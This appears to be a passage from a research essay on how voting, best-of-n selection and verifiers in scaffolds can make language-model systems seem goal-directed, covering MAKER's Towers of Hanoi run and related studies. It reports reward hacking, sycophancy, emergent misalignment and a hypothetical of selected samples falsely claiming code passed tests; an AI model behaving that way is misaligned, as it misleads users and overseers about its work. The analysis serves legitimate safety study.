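A model's preference sometimes depends on an option's label or position rather than its content. Ding reordered the options of 48 GPQA questions in two random ways and took 50 samples from each version. In both the original and the shuffled orders, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini chose option D only about 15% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from an even spread. The winning answer had the same content across orders on 56% of questions for GPT-4.1 and 35% for GPT-4.1 mini. On the remaining questions,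 a scaffold that always received the options in one order could have returned a steady answer that depended partly on that order.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D after each. No choice was correct, yet the choices of some pairs of models had correlations as high as 0.35. They also agreed more often than chance by Cohen's kappa, which accounts for how often each model chose each letter overall, so the models must have been responding to the same features of the strings. A scaffold that voted over repeated samples for one string could return the same letter again and again, even though the letter would not reflect any fact or help with any task.

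Position also matters in long documents. Byerly and Khashabi (2026), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, on tasks with thousands of words of input. They compared a single answer at temperature 0 with an answer selected from eight samples at temperature 1. Selection did not significantly improve results in 53 of 56 model-task combinations.

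Most of that evidence concerns selection by a verifier rather than majority voting. For tasks with free-form answers, Byerly and Khashabi had GPT-4o choose the best of the eight samples. They took a plain vote only on QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about long texts, where it significantly lowered accuracy for four of the eight models and raised it for none. The voting runs also used a higher temperature, so some of the loss may come from the more random samples.

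Byerly and Khashabi's controlled experiment gives clearer evidence about the effect of position. They gave a model 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and asked it to identify that document. They placed the document at the beginning, middle or end, and accuracy fell steadily the later it appeared. When it was the last of 30, none of the eight samples identified it in nearly 60% of cases, so no vote or verifier could have selected it. In one of their examples, the right document was last and seven of the eight samples relied on the first.

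When the useful document always comes first, the system reliably picks it out, and an observer might conclude that it seeks relevant information. Moving the document shows that part of this reliability comes from a bias toward the beginning of the text.

### When different models share their errors

A consensus ensemble can correct fewer mistakes when its members often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on public leaderboards. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On one of the leaderboards, where each question had three wrong options, random errors would match a third of the time. Two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so building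 an ensemble from the strongest models may make its errors more alike.

Later studies found similar overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84%, less than the best single model's 91%, although at least one model was right on 98% of the questions. Ding found overlap between models from different companies. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of those. Their preferences for certain answer letters would alone have produced about five matches. For Claude Opus 4.7, six of twelve matched, which could be chance.

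Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept a false claim. If the models do so at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, it is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured within model families using one of their methods, the share of false claims that both accept would be 9.8%. With 0.26, their average across families, it would be 8.2%. Replacing one model with another from the same family that accepts only 10% of false claims would lower the share to 6.3%, even at the higher correlation.

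The gain was smaller still in their measurements on 15 open-weight models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. With one type of probe, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims if the models were from the same family and 8.9% if they were from different families. With another type, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4% for pairs from the same family.

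Biases cancel in an ensemble only when the models favor different wrong answers. Suppose three models each give the right answer in 40% of samples and one wrong answer in 60%. A vote over samples from any one model nearly always returns its wrong answer. If the three wrong answers are all different, each makes up only 20% of the pooled samples, and the right answer wins a vote over 99 of them about 99% of the time. If two models share a wrong answer, it ties with the right one at 40%. If all three share it, it makes up 60% of the pool and nearly always wins.

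Real ensembles fall at different points on this scale, depending partly on question format. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found some problems that no model solved in open-ended mathematics, programming and GPQA without answer options. When the GPQA questions included answer options, almost every one was answered correctly by at least one model. Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses, since a model that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time. Voting picks the most common answer, so a correct answer that few models give wins only if the wrong answers are sufficiently scattered.

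Models can share a pattern of errors without having learned the same falsehood. When Ali compared 24 models, the largest common pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. The pattern stayed with the letters when Ali rotated the options, and it depended mainly on one small 2024 model, Llama 3.2 1B. Without that model, only a smaller excess remained.

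## Best-of-n and verifiers: selection by a standard of its own

A rare answer can win a plain vote only if the other samples are split among many different answers. With best-of-n selection, if one sample in a hundred gets the verifier's highest score, the scaffold returns it even when the other ninety-nine agree on a different answer.

### How a rare behaviour becomes common

Best-of-n ranks the samples by score and returns the highest, usually breaking ties at random. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes this ranking from a pass-or-reject variant, in which the verifier judges each sample separately against a fixed requirement. The scaffold returns a sample that passed, either the first or one picked at random, or nothing if none did. The experimenter who kept only the runs that ended at the food selected in the same way,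 so the records showed a rat that always found it.

Requiring answers to pass a verifier can lower the success rate when there are few samples. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) examined a programming agent that solved 32.5% of its tasks with one attempt each. Requiring that attempt to pass a verifier lowered the rate to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct work and the agent had no second attempt.

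Suppose that a behaviour appears in a proportion p of samples and that the verifier always prefers it. The scaffold fails to return it only if all n samples lack it. One sample lacks it with probability 1 − p, and n independent samples all lack it with probability (1 − p)^n, so

P(behaviour returned) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, the chance that every sample lacks the behaviour is 0.99^100, or 37%, so the scaffold returns the behaviour 63% of the time. With 300 samples, it does so 95% of the time. If the other 99% of samples mostly agreed with one another, a majority vote would almost never return the behaviour.

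The formula holds for one prompt at a time, because p differs between prompts. In data that Iyengar analysed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) had an average success rate of 27% per attempt across 128 mathematics problems. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. With thousands of samples per problem, at least one was correct on 98% of the problems, while the accuracy of majority voting stayed near 43%.

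### How far selection can move the output

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each output when no two outputs have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a sample scores no higher than output y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y when every sample scores no higher than y and at least one of them is y:

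P(best-of-n returns y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so doubling all of them doesn't change which output is selected. It can multiply the probability of an output by at most n. Something the model does once in a million samples will therefore appear, on average, at most once in 10,000 outputs of a best-of-100 scaffold, however highly the verifier scores it.

The usual measure of the overall shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each output, take the logarithm of the factor by which selection has multiplied its probability, then average over the outputs that selection returns. The result is zero if selection changes nothing. For best-of-n it can be no larger than

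log n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation replaces each sample's score with its rank u, the share of the model's samples that it beats. The ranks of single samples are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n ranks falls below u with probability u^n, so its density is n·u^(n−1), which is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of that rank. The average logarithm of this factor is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the highest of n ranks, log u averages −1/n, which gives the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. The limit grows slowly, from 3.6 for 100 samples to 5.9 for 1,000.

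Beirami and colleagues show that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper limit. If a model has only two possible outputs and they are equally likely, selection can at most double the probability of one of them, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.7, while the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when every output is very improbable. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, or about 0.02 for 100 samples and a δ of one in a million. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves matching limits for several other measures of divergence.

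Most long texts are improbable enough for the formula to be accurate. But an observer looking for goals usually counts final answers or actions, and there are far fewer possible answers or actions than possible texts. For the behaviour that best-of-100 raises from 1% to 63%, the divergence is 2.3 if we count only whether the behaviour occurs, compared with the formula's limit of 3.6.

The shift also depends on which outputs the verifier scores highly. In *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) studied soft best-of-n, which picks among the samples at random but gives higher-scoring ones more weight. An earlier upper limit on the shift used only the number of samples, the range of the scores and the strength of the weighting. In a test with eight possible outputs, Phan and colleagues kept all three fixed and changed only which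 outputs had high scores. The shift was small when the model was already likely to produce the high-scoring outputs and much larger when they were rare. Their own limit reflects this difference and is at most log 2 above the shift that unlimited samples would produce.

A large n is weak evidence that selection has changed the answers much. If a model already gives the top-scoring answer in 90% of samples, selection can raise that rate by at most 10 percentage points, however large n is.

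### Where the verifier's standard comes from

Some scaffolds score each sample by the probability the model assigned to it. As n grows, such a scaffold returns the model's most probable text more often. Retraining the model would also change the standard used for selection, just as it would change the result of a plain majority vote.

Likelihood is often a poor guide to correctness. Cheng and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from two versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small 2025 model. The average likelihood per word-piece separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly in the base version, and hardly at all in the version tuned to follow instructions. A second likelihood score seemed to work well on the tuned version, but Cheng and colleagues attributed this to the model's answers already being concentrated.

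Asking the model whether each answer was correct, then comparing the probabilities of a tick and a cross, produced better rankings. This standard also comes from the model, but it can favour an answer that the model rarely gives.

A reward model is a separate network trained on comparisons between pairs of replies to predict which one people would prefer. It applies the same standard whichever model supplies the samples. Some scaffolds instead use a general language model as a judge, with written instructions about what to look for. In both cases the standard comes partly from training, and no one can inspect it in full.

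External tests apply a standard that someone wrote down. Stroebl and colleagues distinguish proof checkers, which never pass an invalid proof, from software tests, which pass any program that handles the cases their writer thought of. Even a perfect checker applies only its written standard, so a proof checker will pass a valid proof of a trivial statement as readily as a valid proof of an important one.

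### One model, two apparent goals

Suppose two firms use the same model to answer support messages, and each firm's scaffold draws 25 samples per message. When a customer writes about a broken kettle, the model offers a replacement in 60% of samples, offers a refund in 20% and sends repair instructions in 20%. One firm's verifier scores replies by how satisfied the customer is likely to be, and ranks the refund first, the replacement second and the instructions last. The other firm's verifier scores replies by how little they cost, and ranks them in the reverse order.

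| Action | One sample | Majority vote | Best-of-25, customer satisfaction | Best-of-25, low cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 60% | about 98% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Refund | 20% | about 1% | 99.6% | practically 0 |
| Repair instructions | 20% | about 1% | practically 0 | 99.6% |

An observer of the first scaffold would see nearly every customer get a refund and might conclude that the system aims to please them. An observer of the second might conclude that it aims to save the company money. The model behaves identically in both. It leans towards replacements, but this hardly shows in either scaffold's output, although a majority vote would have made it look like a firm policy. These outputs give no reason to attribute either goal to the model, though whether a verifier's standard should count as a goal of the whole system is a separate question.

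The model still limits which goals a verifier can make the system appear to have. If the model offered refunds in only one sample in a thousand, the first scaffold would return a refund 2.5% of the time and a replacement nearly all the rest. To the observer, the system would seem to prefer replacements, even though the verifier ranks refunds higher.

### Errors that selection exploits

Real verifiers pass some bad samples and reject some good ones. Iyengar gives a formula for the pass-or-reject variant when the scaffold picks at random among the samples that pass. Let p be the probability that a sample is correct, τ the probability that a correct sample passes, and f the probability that a wrong one does. A sample passes with probability s = τp + f(1 − p), and

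P(output is correct) = (τp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

The first factor is the share of passing samples that are correct, which does not change as n grows. The second is the chance that at least one sample passes, which approaches 1. With p = 0.01, a verifier that passes every correct sample and 1% of wrong ones gives a correct output 44% of the time at n = 100, compared with 63% for a perfect verifier. Increasing n cannot raise this rate above about 50%, because wrong samples are 99 times as common as correct ones, so about as many wrong samples pass as correct ones.

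Stroebl and colleagues found such ceilings in practice. They used the original tests of two programming benchmarks to select programs, then checked the selected programs with much more thorough tests. Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models, so some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o (2024) even with unlimited samples. When they penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free.

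On one of the same benchmarks, Iyengar found that the tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak 2023 model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This result and that of Stroebl and colleagues can both hold, because Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and all correct programs pass. At Iyengar's two rates, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, against 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's figure is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests miss a larger share of them.

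Adding more judges does not always help, because they can make the same mistakes, and a vote strengthens the majority opinion among judges just as it does among a model's samples. In Iyengar's data, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one judgement with a majority vote of nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and success barely changed. On GPQA, where fewer wrong answers were accepted by most of the judges, the same change raised success by up to 4.8 percentage points.

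Ranking by score also suffers from the winner's curse. A sample can come first because it is good or because the verifier has overrated it, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a badly overrated sample. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured the effect with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (2024) and a learned reward model, drawing up to 512 samples per question. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

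Yu and colleagues reduced the damage by training a second network on the model's typical replies and lowering the score of any reply that this network rated atypical. With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 samples was 81.1%. Choosing the reply rated most typical, without using the reward model, gave 80.3%, so the reward model's scores added less than one percentage point.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three patterns in accuracy besides a rise followed by a fall: steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. A verifier that overrates every sample by the same amount, for example, does no harm, because their ranking stays the same.

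The rise and fall was the main finding of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the effect of the reward model's training data. In its theory, the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the divergence or of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, whichever is smaller. For best-of-n, the divergence is about log n, so extra samples stop helping once n is large compared with the training data. This rule closely fitted the results of experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for human judges.

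These errors matter for judging goals because the output can look like deliberate cheating. Suppose that 1% of a model's samples falsely claim that a program has passed its tests, and that the verifier rates these samples highest. Best-of-100 selection would return a false claim 63% of the time, and an observer might think that the system has learned to deceive its verifier. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a single round of best-of-n can exploit a scoring error without any learning, and that nothing in the system needs to represent the error.

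### When selection amplifies a behaviour

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives a general condition for when selection makes a behaviour more common. Proposition 3.2 concerns best-of-n selection among independent samples for one prompt. Let η(s) be the probability that a sample with score s shows the behaviour.

- If η(s) never falls as s rises, the selected output shows the behaviour at least as often as a single sample does, and its rate never falls as n grows.
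- If η(s) never rises as s rises, the selected output shows the behaviour at most as often as a single sample does, and its rate never rises as n grows.

The highest of n scores is below a given value only if all n scores are, so the winning score tends to be higher than the score of a single sample. The scaffold selects only by score, so a winner with score s shows the behaviour with probability η(s), like any other sample with that score. The rate of the behaviour in the output is therefore the average of η over the winning scores. If η rises with the score, selection raises this average above the rate for single samples.

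The proposition's title contains "iff", but the proof shows only that these conditions are sufficient. When η rises and then falls as the score increases, whether best-of-n makes the behaviour more or less common can depend on n. Suppose that a verifier gives low, middle and high scores equally often, and that the behaviour appears in 10%, 50% and 20% of the samples with those scores. The behaviour then appears 27% of the time with a single sample, 29% with best-of-two and 21% with best-of-ten.

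Developers can estimate η before they deploy a scaffold by scoring a batch of samples and comparing how often the behaviour appears at each score level. Selection can make a behaviour more common even if the verifier wasn't designed to measure it. For example, if a verifier that scores politeness gives higher scores to replies that agree with the user, selection will increase agreement with users who are wrong.

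### What happens when a model trains on selected outputs

Africa and Mani's experiment concerns training, so it does not directly measure the output of a best-of-n scaffold. They tested seven methods of consistency training, which teaches a model to agree with itself across different samples, prompts or ways of answering. Five of the methods had the model write new answers, then chose, filtered or revised those answers and trained the model on the result. The other two trained the model to produce similar output or internal activity whether or not a prompt contained a biasing phrase.

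They applied these methods to 108 open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned to misbehave in one of four ways. Some models exploited flaws in how a task was scored, which is called reward hacking. Some showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour, here giving risky financial advice, leads to harmful behaviour elsewhere. Others were sycophantic and confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. The rest relied on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews.

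Reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%, while sycophancy fell in only 25% and mostly rose. Reliance on the misleading cue fell in half the runs, as expected by chance. In ten runs on 70-billion-parameter models, however, reward hacking never fell, and it rose by 23 percentage points on average.

Africa and Mani attribute most of the effect to labelling, meaning producing the new training answers, rather than to selecting among them. In most cases η varied by less than ten percentage points between low and high scores, so under their proposition, selection should have little effect. In one test they varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16. Using a single candidate, which leaves nothing to select, reduced reward hacking about as much as using any larger number, or more. Training a model on its own temperature-zero answers, also without selection, reduced both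 reward hacking and emergent misalignment.

Selection may contribute more to the rise in sycophancy. Training on temperature-zero answers left sycophancy almost unchanged, while four of the five methods that generate answers raised it by 4 to 8 points on average. But only one of those four picks the highest-scoring of several candidates, and another method that does so lowered sycophancy slightly. Most of the methods also used random sampling, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of selection from that of temperature.

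Another test gives clearer evidence because it chose the training answers by ordinary best-of-n selection with an independently trained reward model. Sycophancy fell in only two of its twenty runs, though the average rise was just 1.5 points.

Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy survives consistency training because it is more uniform than reward hacking. The sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. The effect of consistency training also depended on earlier training. It raised sycophancy by about 20 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B (2024) but had almost no effect in the version already tuned on human preferences.

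## Voting at every step of a long task

A scaffold can also take a vote at every step of a long task and build each step on the previous step's winning answer. The system can then follow one course of action for thousands of steps, which looks even more like pursuing a goal than repeatedly giving the same answer to one question.

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the 20-disk puzzle in the minimum 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

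Single reasoning models had begun to fail much earlier, at about eight disks, or 255 moves, according to *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes such failures to small random errors that add up rather than to a breakdown in reasoning. Splitting the task into single moves is not enough to prevent them. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), Su, Marques and colleagues let a model make one move at a time and see the result, but its performance still collapsed. Its choices seemed to settle on one preferred move, so success depended on whether that move was right.

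### How MAKER chooses a move

MAKER's model, GPT-4.1 mini, receives the current position and replies with one move and the resulting position. The scaffold counts two replies as votes for the same answer only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly. It keeps sampling until one answer has k more votes than any other, a rule called *first-to-ahead-by-k*. It then records the winning move and puts the winning position into the prompt for the next move.

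Before counting votes, the scaffold discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model misjudged which moves were legal and repeated the same arguments until it reached the length limit. Discarding long or badly formatted replies helped most at moves where several samples went wrong together. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong at no more than one or two moves in the whole run. This happened at many more moves when the scaffold accepted long replies and repaired their formatting.

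This filter is a verifier, but it checks only that a move consists of three whole numbers and that the new position contains each of the 20 disks exactly once. It does not check whether the move is legal or useful. At move 10,241, some samples treated the bottom disk on a peg as the top one and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. One put disk 13 on top of disk 2, which is against the rules, and the filter accepted it. The correct reply won only after 18 votes, far more than any other move needed.

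### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose that only two replies are possible, a right one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right reply k votes ahead. Swapping every vote gives a mirror sequence that ends with the wrong reply k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as probable as its mirror. Every winning sequence has such a mirror, so the same ratio holds between the two replies' chances of winning, and

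P(right reply wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Meyerson and colleagues treat this as the worst case, because all the wrong votes go to the same reply. With an error rate of 1% per sample, the odds in favour of the right reply are 99^k to 1.

| Lead required (k) | How often the vote picks a wrong move | Chance of 1,048,575 faultless moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
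| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

At a 1% error rate, requiring a lead of one more vote makes errors about 99 times rarer, so the task can be about 99 times longer at the same risk. For a 90% chance of a faultless run, a lead of k = 3 is enough for about 100,000 moves, k = 4 for 10 million and k = 5 for a billion. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Reaching a lead of four takes only 4.1 votes on average. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was below 1%, and Meyerson and colleagues calculated that k = 3 would give at least a 95% chance of success.

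### When most samples choose the wrong move

The formula also applies to wrong moves. If the model produces a particular wrong move in 60% of samples, a vote with k = 10 selects that move 98% of the time. Such a vote takes 48 samples on average, about half as many as a fixed-size vote needs to select it as reliably.

A single move like this can ruin a long run. The right move's chance of winning the vote falls from 23% at k = 3 to 1.7% at k = 10, so requiring a larger lead makes an error-free run less likely. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) calls MAKER's voting "stochastic redundancy", which cannot correct an error that most samples share.

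In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found moves of this kind in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty cell. They had OpenAI's o4-mini model (2025) choose each move by voting until one move led by three votes. It solved 76% of puzzles with n = 11, which take 143 moves, but 16% with n = 12 and none with n = 13. The model rarely erred on most moves, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few. In those cases, it had usually chosen a correct move and then left out a checker while copying a long row of identical ones. Each call saw only the current position, so no later call could correct the mistake.

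A copying error caused the same wrong position to come up in run after run, though an observer might look for a purpose behind it. The difficult moves also differed between models, so they were not simply the hardest parts of the puzzle.

### Where MAKER's direction comes from

Every MAKER prompt contains the rules, a three-disk example, the previous move and the current position. It also states that the goal is to move the whole stack to the third peg. But the model does not need this statement to choose a move, because the prompt includes a procedure:

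- If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move the smallest disk clockwise, from the first peg to the second, the second to the third, or the third to the first.
- If the previous move did move the smallest disk, make the only legal move that does not involve it.

The procedure does not specify a destination peg. It moves an even number of disks from the first peg to the third, and an odd number from the first peg to the second. If someone ran MAKER with 19 disks and the same prompts, a model that followed the procedure would build the stack on the second peg, even though every prompt gave the third as the destination.

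The scaffold stops after a preset number of moves, so it does not check the destination either. *Different aspects of the Tower of Hanoi game* gives a standard form of this solution, Olive's algorithm, which uses the goal peg to choose the first move and to decide when to stop. In MAKER, the researchers instead settled both in advance by writing "clockwise" into the prompt and fixing the number of moves.

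A two-disk puzzle shows what happens if someone interferes. After two of its three moves, the large disk is on the third peg and the small disk is on the second. If someone then puts the small disk back on the first peg, moving it to the third peg would solve the puzzle. But the prompt still lists the large disk's move as the previous one, so the procedure sends the small disk clockwise to the second peg. Because the small disk has just moved, the large disk must leave the third peg next. If the calls continued, the disks would cycle through six positions forever without forming a stack. If the prompt instead listed the interference as the previous move, the procedure would stack both disks on the second peg.

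The same problem affects nearly every position of the 20-disk puzzle. Each disk can be on any of three pegs, which gives 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, legal positions. The procedure leads to a full stack on the third peg only from the 1,048,576 positions on the original route, or 0.03% of the total. This is because the procedure is reversible. Any position and last-moved disk can have come from at most one previous situation, so only one chain of situations ends in the finished stack. Even if someone moved the disks to another position on that route, the preset number of moves would be wrong.

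A player has to take the destination into account to solve the puzzle from any legal position. Walsh's *The Generalized Towers of Hanoi for Space-Deficient Computers and Forgetful Humans* gives a method that starts with the largest disk and the destination peg, then works out which peg each smaller disk should go to in turn. This determines the first move, and simple rules determine the rest.

After such interference, a model might depart from MAKER's procedure because the prompt also states the goal. In the two-disk case, it might choose the move that would finish the puzzle. If most samples made that move, the vote would return it, which would be some evidence that the model was choosing moves for their outcome. Meyerson and colleagues did not test this, and they prompted the model for the move that follows the procedure. The puzzles in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*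 (2025) would be more informative, since their starting and target positions are random, so no fixed direction of movement would solve them all.

The procedure and the starting position are enough to explain the direction of the run that MAKER completed. Voting made the system follow the procedure accurately, and it would have done the same for a procedure that kept returning to the same positions. The system also did not show persistence, in the sense of returning to a course after a disturbance, because the vote removed wrong moves before the scaffold made them.

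Removing a vote from a different system had a similar effect. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) describes a simulation of commuters in which a model answers ten times per simulated day for each type of commuter, and a vote combines the answers. Without the vote, the commuters' choices followed broadly the same trends but were more scattered, because one unusual answer could influence all the following days.

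### Actions that cannot be undone

In MAKER, each sample only proposes an action, and the scaffold carries out only the winning proposal. Step-by-step voting therefore works even for actions such as deleting a file or sending a payment, although a wrong winner is final once the scaffold acts on it. Comparing whole attempts after they have run requires a separate copy of the environment for each. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, point out that an agent working on a user's own computer has no such copies.

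Bhandari and colleagues applied best-of-n selection to single actions. At each turn, one model proposed four or eight actions, a stronger model picked one, and the scaffold carried out only that one. On 89 computer tasks, Qwen3.6-35B's success rate rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with four proposals and to 55.2% with eight. The agent also took 40% to 50% fewer turns. In a sample of harder tasks, a language-model judge found Qwen3.6 repeating failed commands in 42% of runs without selection and about 25% of runs with it.

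The agent thus looked more purposeful, although the same model proposed its actions. Unlike MAKER's vote, the selection applied a standard of its own, because the prompt told the stronger model to choose the action most likely to make real progress on the task. Compared with a random pick among the proposals, the stronger model chose more edits and tests and fewer commands that only read files.

### Steps that cannot be compared

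Exact matching works for the Towers of Hanoi because the procedure allows only one correct reply at each move. Checkers Jumping sometimes has several good moves. Pushkin and Abbé's prompt first lets the model choose any of them, but its detailed instructions then require the first on a list. This rule in the prompt gives the samples a common answer, and it also determines which of the good routes the system follows.

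Open-ended steps, such as writing a program or dividing a problem into parts, rarely produce identical replies. In a separate experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues had a model propose several ways to split each problem, then sampled further calls that each chose one of the proposals. The scaffold could count these choices as votes because they came from a short list. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers.

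Another solution is to compare results instead of steps. For programming tasks, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) runs each finished program against tests and counts the result as a vote for "pass" or "fail". If two programs out of five pass, the majority vote is "fail", even though a verifier using the same tests could have selected one of the two that passed.

### Voting on steps and voting on whole plans

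A scaffold could ask for a complete plan in each sample and vote on the plans, but long plans seldom match. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, about one in 23,000 samples of a 1,000-move plan is correct throughout. Under Meyerson and colleagues' assumptions, the correct plan is still 99 times as common as any particular wrong one, so it would win the vote given enough samples. But the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the length of the plan, which is why MAKER votes on single moves.

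Voting on each step works poorly when there are two good routes. For example, a robot facing the middle of a ten-metre wall can go around either end, moving one metre per step. If the model is given only the robot's position and is always equally likely to choose left or right, each vote is effectively a coin toss, so the robot wanders back and forth and takes 25 steps on average to reach an end. If the scaffold instead holds a single vote between whole routes, the choice is still a coin toss, but the robot reaches an end in five steps.

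The result is much worse if the model's samples favour turning back. Suppose that whenever the robot has moved to one side, 60% of samples would send it back towards the middle. Acting on single samples, the robot would reach an end after 54 steps on average. With a vote at k = 10 before every step, it would need about 23 million steps. An observer would see the robot return to the middle of the wall whenever it strays, and might conclude that it wants to be there.

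With the same model, voting on each step can also produce a different choice from voting on whole plans. Suppose that 33% of a model's plans take the north road and then a bridge, 27% take the north road and then a ferry, and 40% take the south road. A vote on whole plans selects the south road. A vote on the first step selects the north road by 60% to 40%, and the next vote selects the bridge by 55% to 45%. With enough samples per vote, either system would follow its route on nearly every run.

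Some systems combine the two methods by letting several overlapping short plans vote on the current step. *VOTE* (2025) describes a robot controller in which the model predicts several actions ahead at each step, so the scaffold has both new and earlier predictions for the current step. If most of the earlier predictions differ from the newest, the scaffold discards the newest and averages the others. This should reduce wavering, but it could delay a necessary change of direction.

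Pushkin and Abbé used overlapping plans to get past the difficult moves in Checkers Jumping. When single-move samples disagreed, their scaffold sampled eight-move sequences from both the current position and the previous one, then counted the current move given by each sequence. With o4-mini, this raised the success rate from 16% to 56% at n = 12 and from zero to 76% at n = 13, but used nearly five times as many tokens as voting on single moves. The answers depended heavily on the starting point. On the hardest move for GPT-5.2 at n = 15, the model was right half the time when it started from that move, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

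## Why scaffold output passes tests of equifinality, persistence and invariance

A scaffold that votes at every step can stay on one course for thousands of moves. In the 1940s and 1950s, several philosophers and scientists proposed defining goals by behaviour much like this. They wanted one account that would cover an animal, a kidney and a homing torpedo, so they looked at what such systems do and left out wishes and intentions.

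### Goals defined by behaviour

Gerd Sommerhoff argued in 1950 that a goal-directed system must be able to change its behaviour to suit its target. Three years later, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite proposed that the distinguishing mark was plasticity, which means moving towards a goal under a variety of circumstances. The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* reproduces a longer list by the biologist E. S. Russell. An organism normally stops acting once it reaches its goal, usually keeps going if it hasn't, and may try another method if one fails. It can also reach the same goal from different starting points, and "the end-state is more constant than the method".

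The philosopher Ernest Nagel based his account of goal-directedness on plasticity and persistence. Plasticity, as Tugby (2024) defines it in *The property of goal-directedness*, is essentially equifinality. One of Nagel's examples was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. When someone drinks, the kidneys remove water faster, and when someone sweats, the muscles release more water into the blood.

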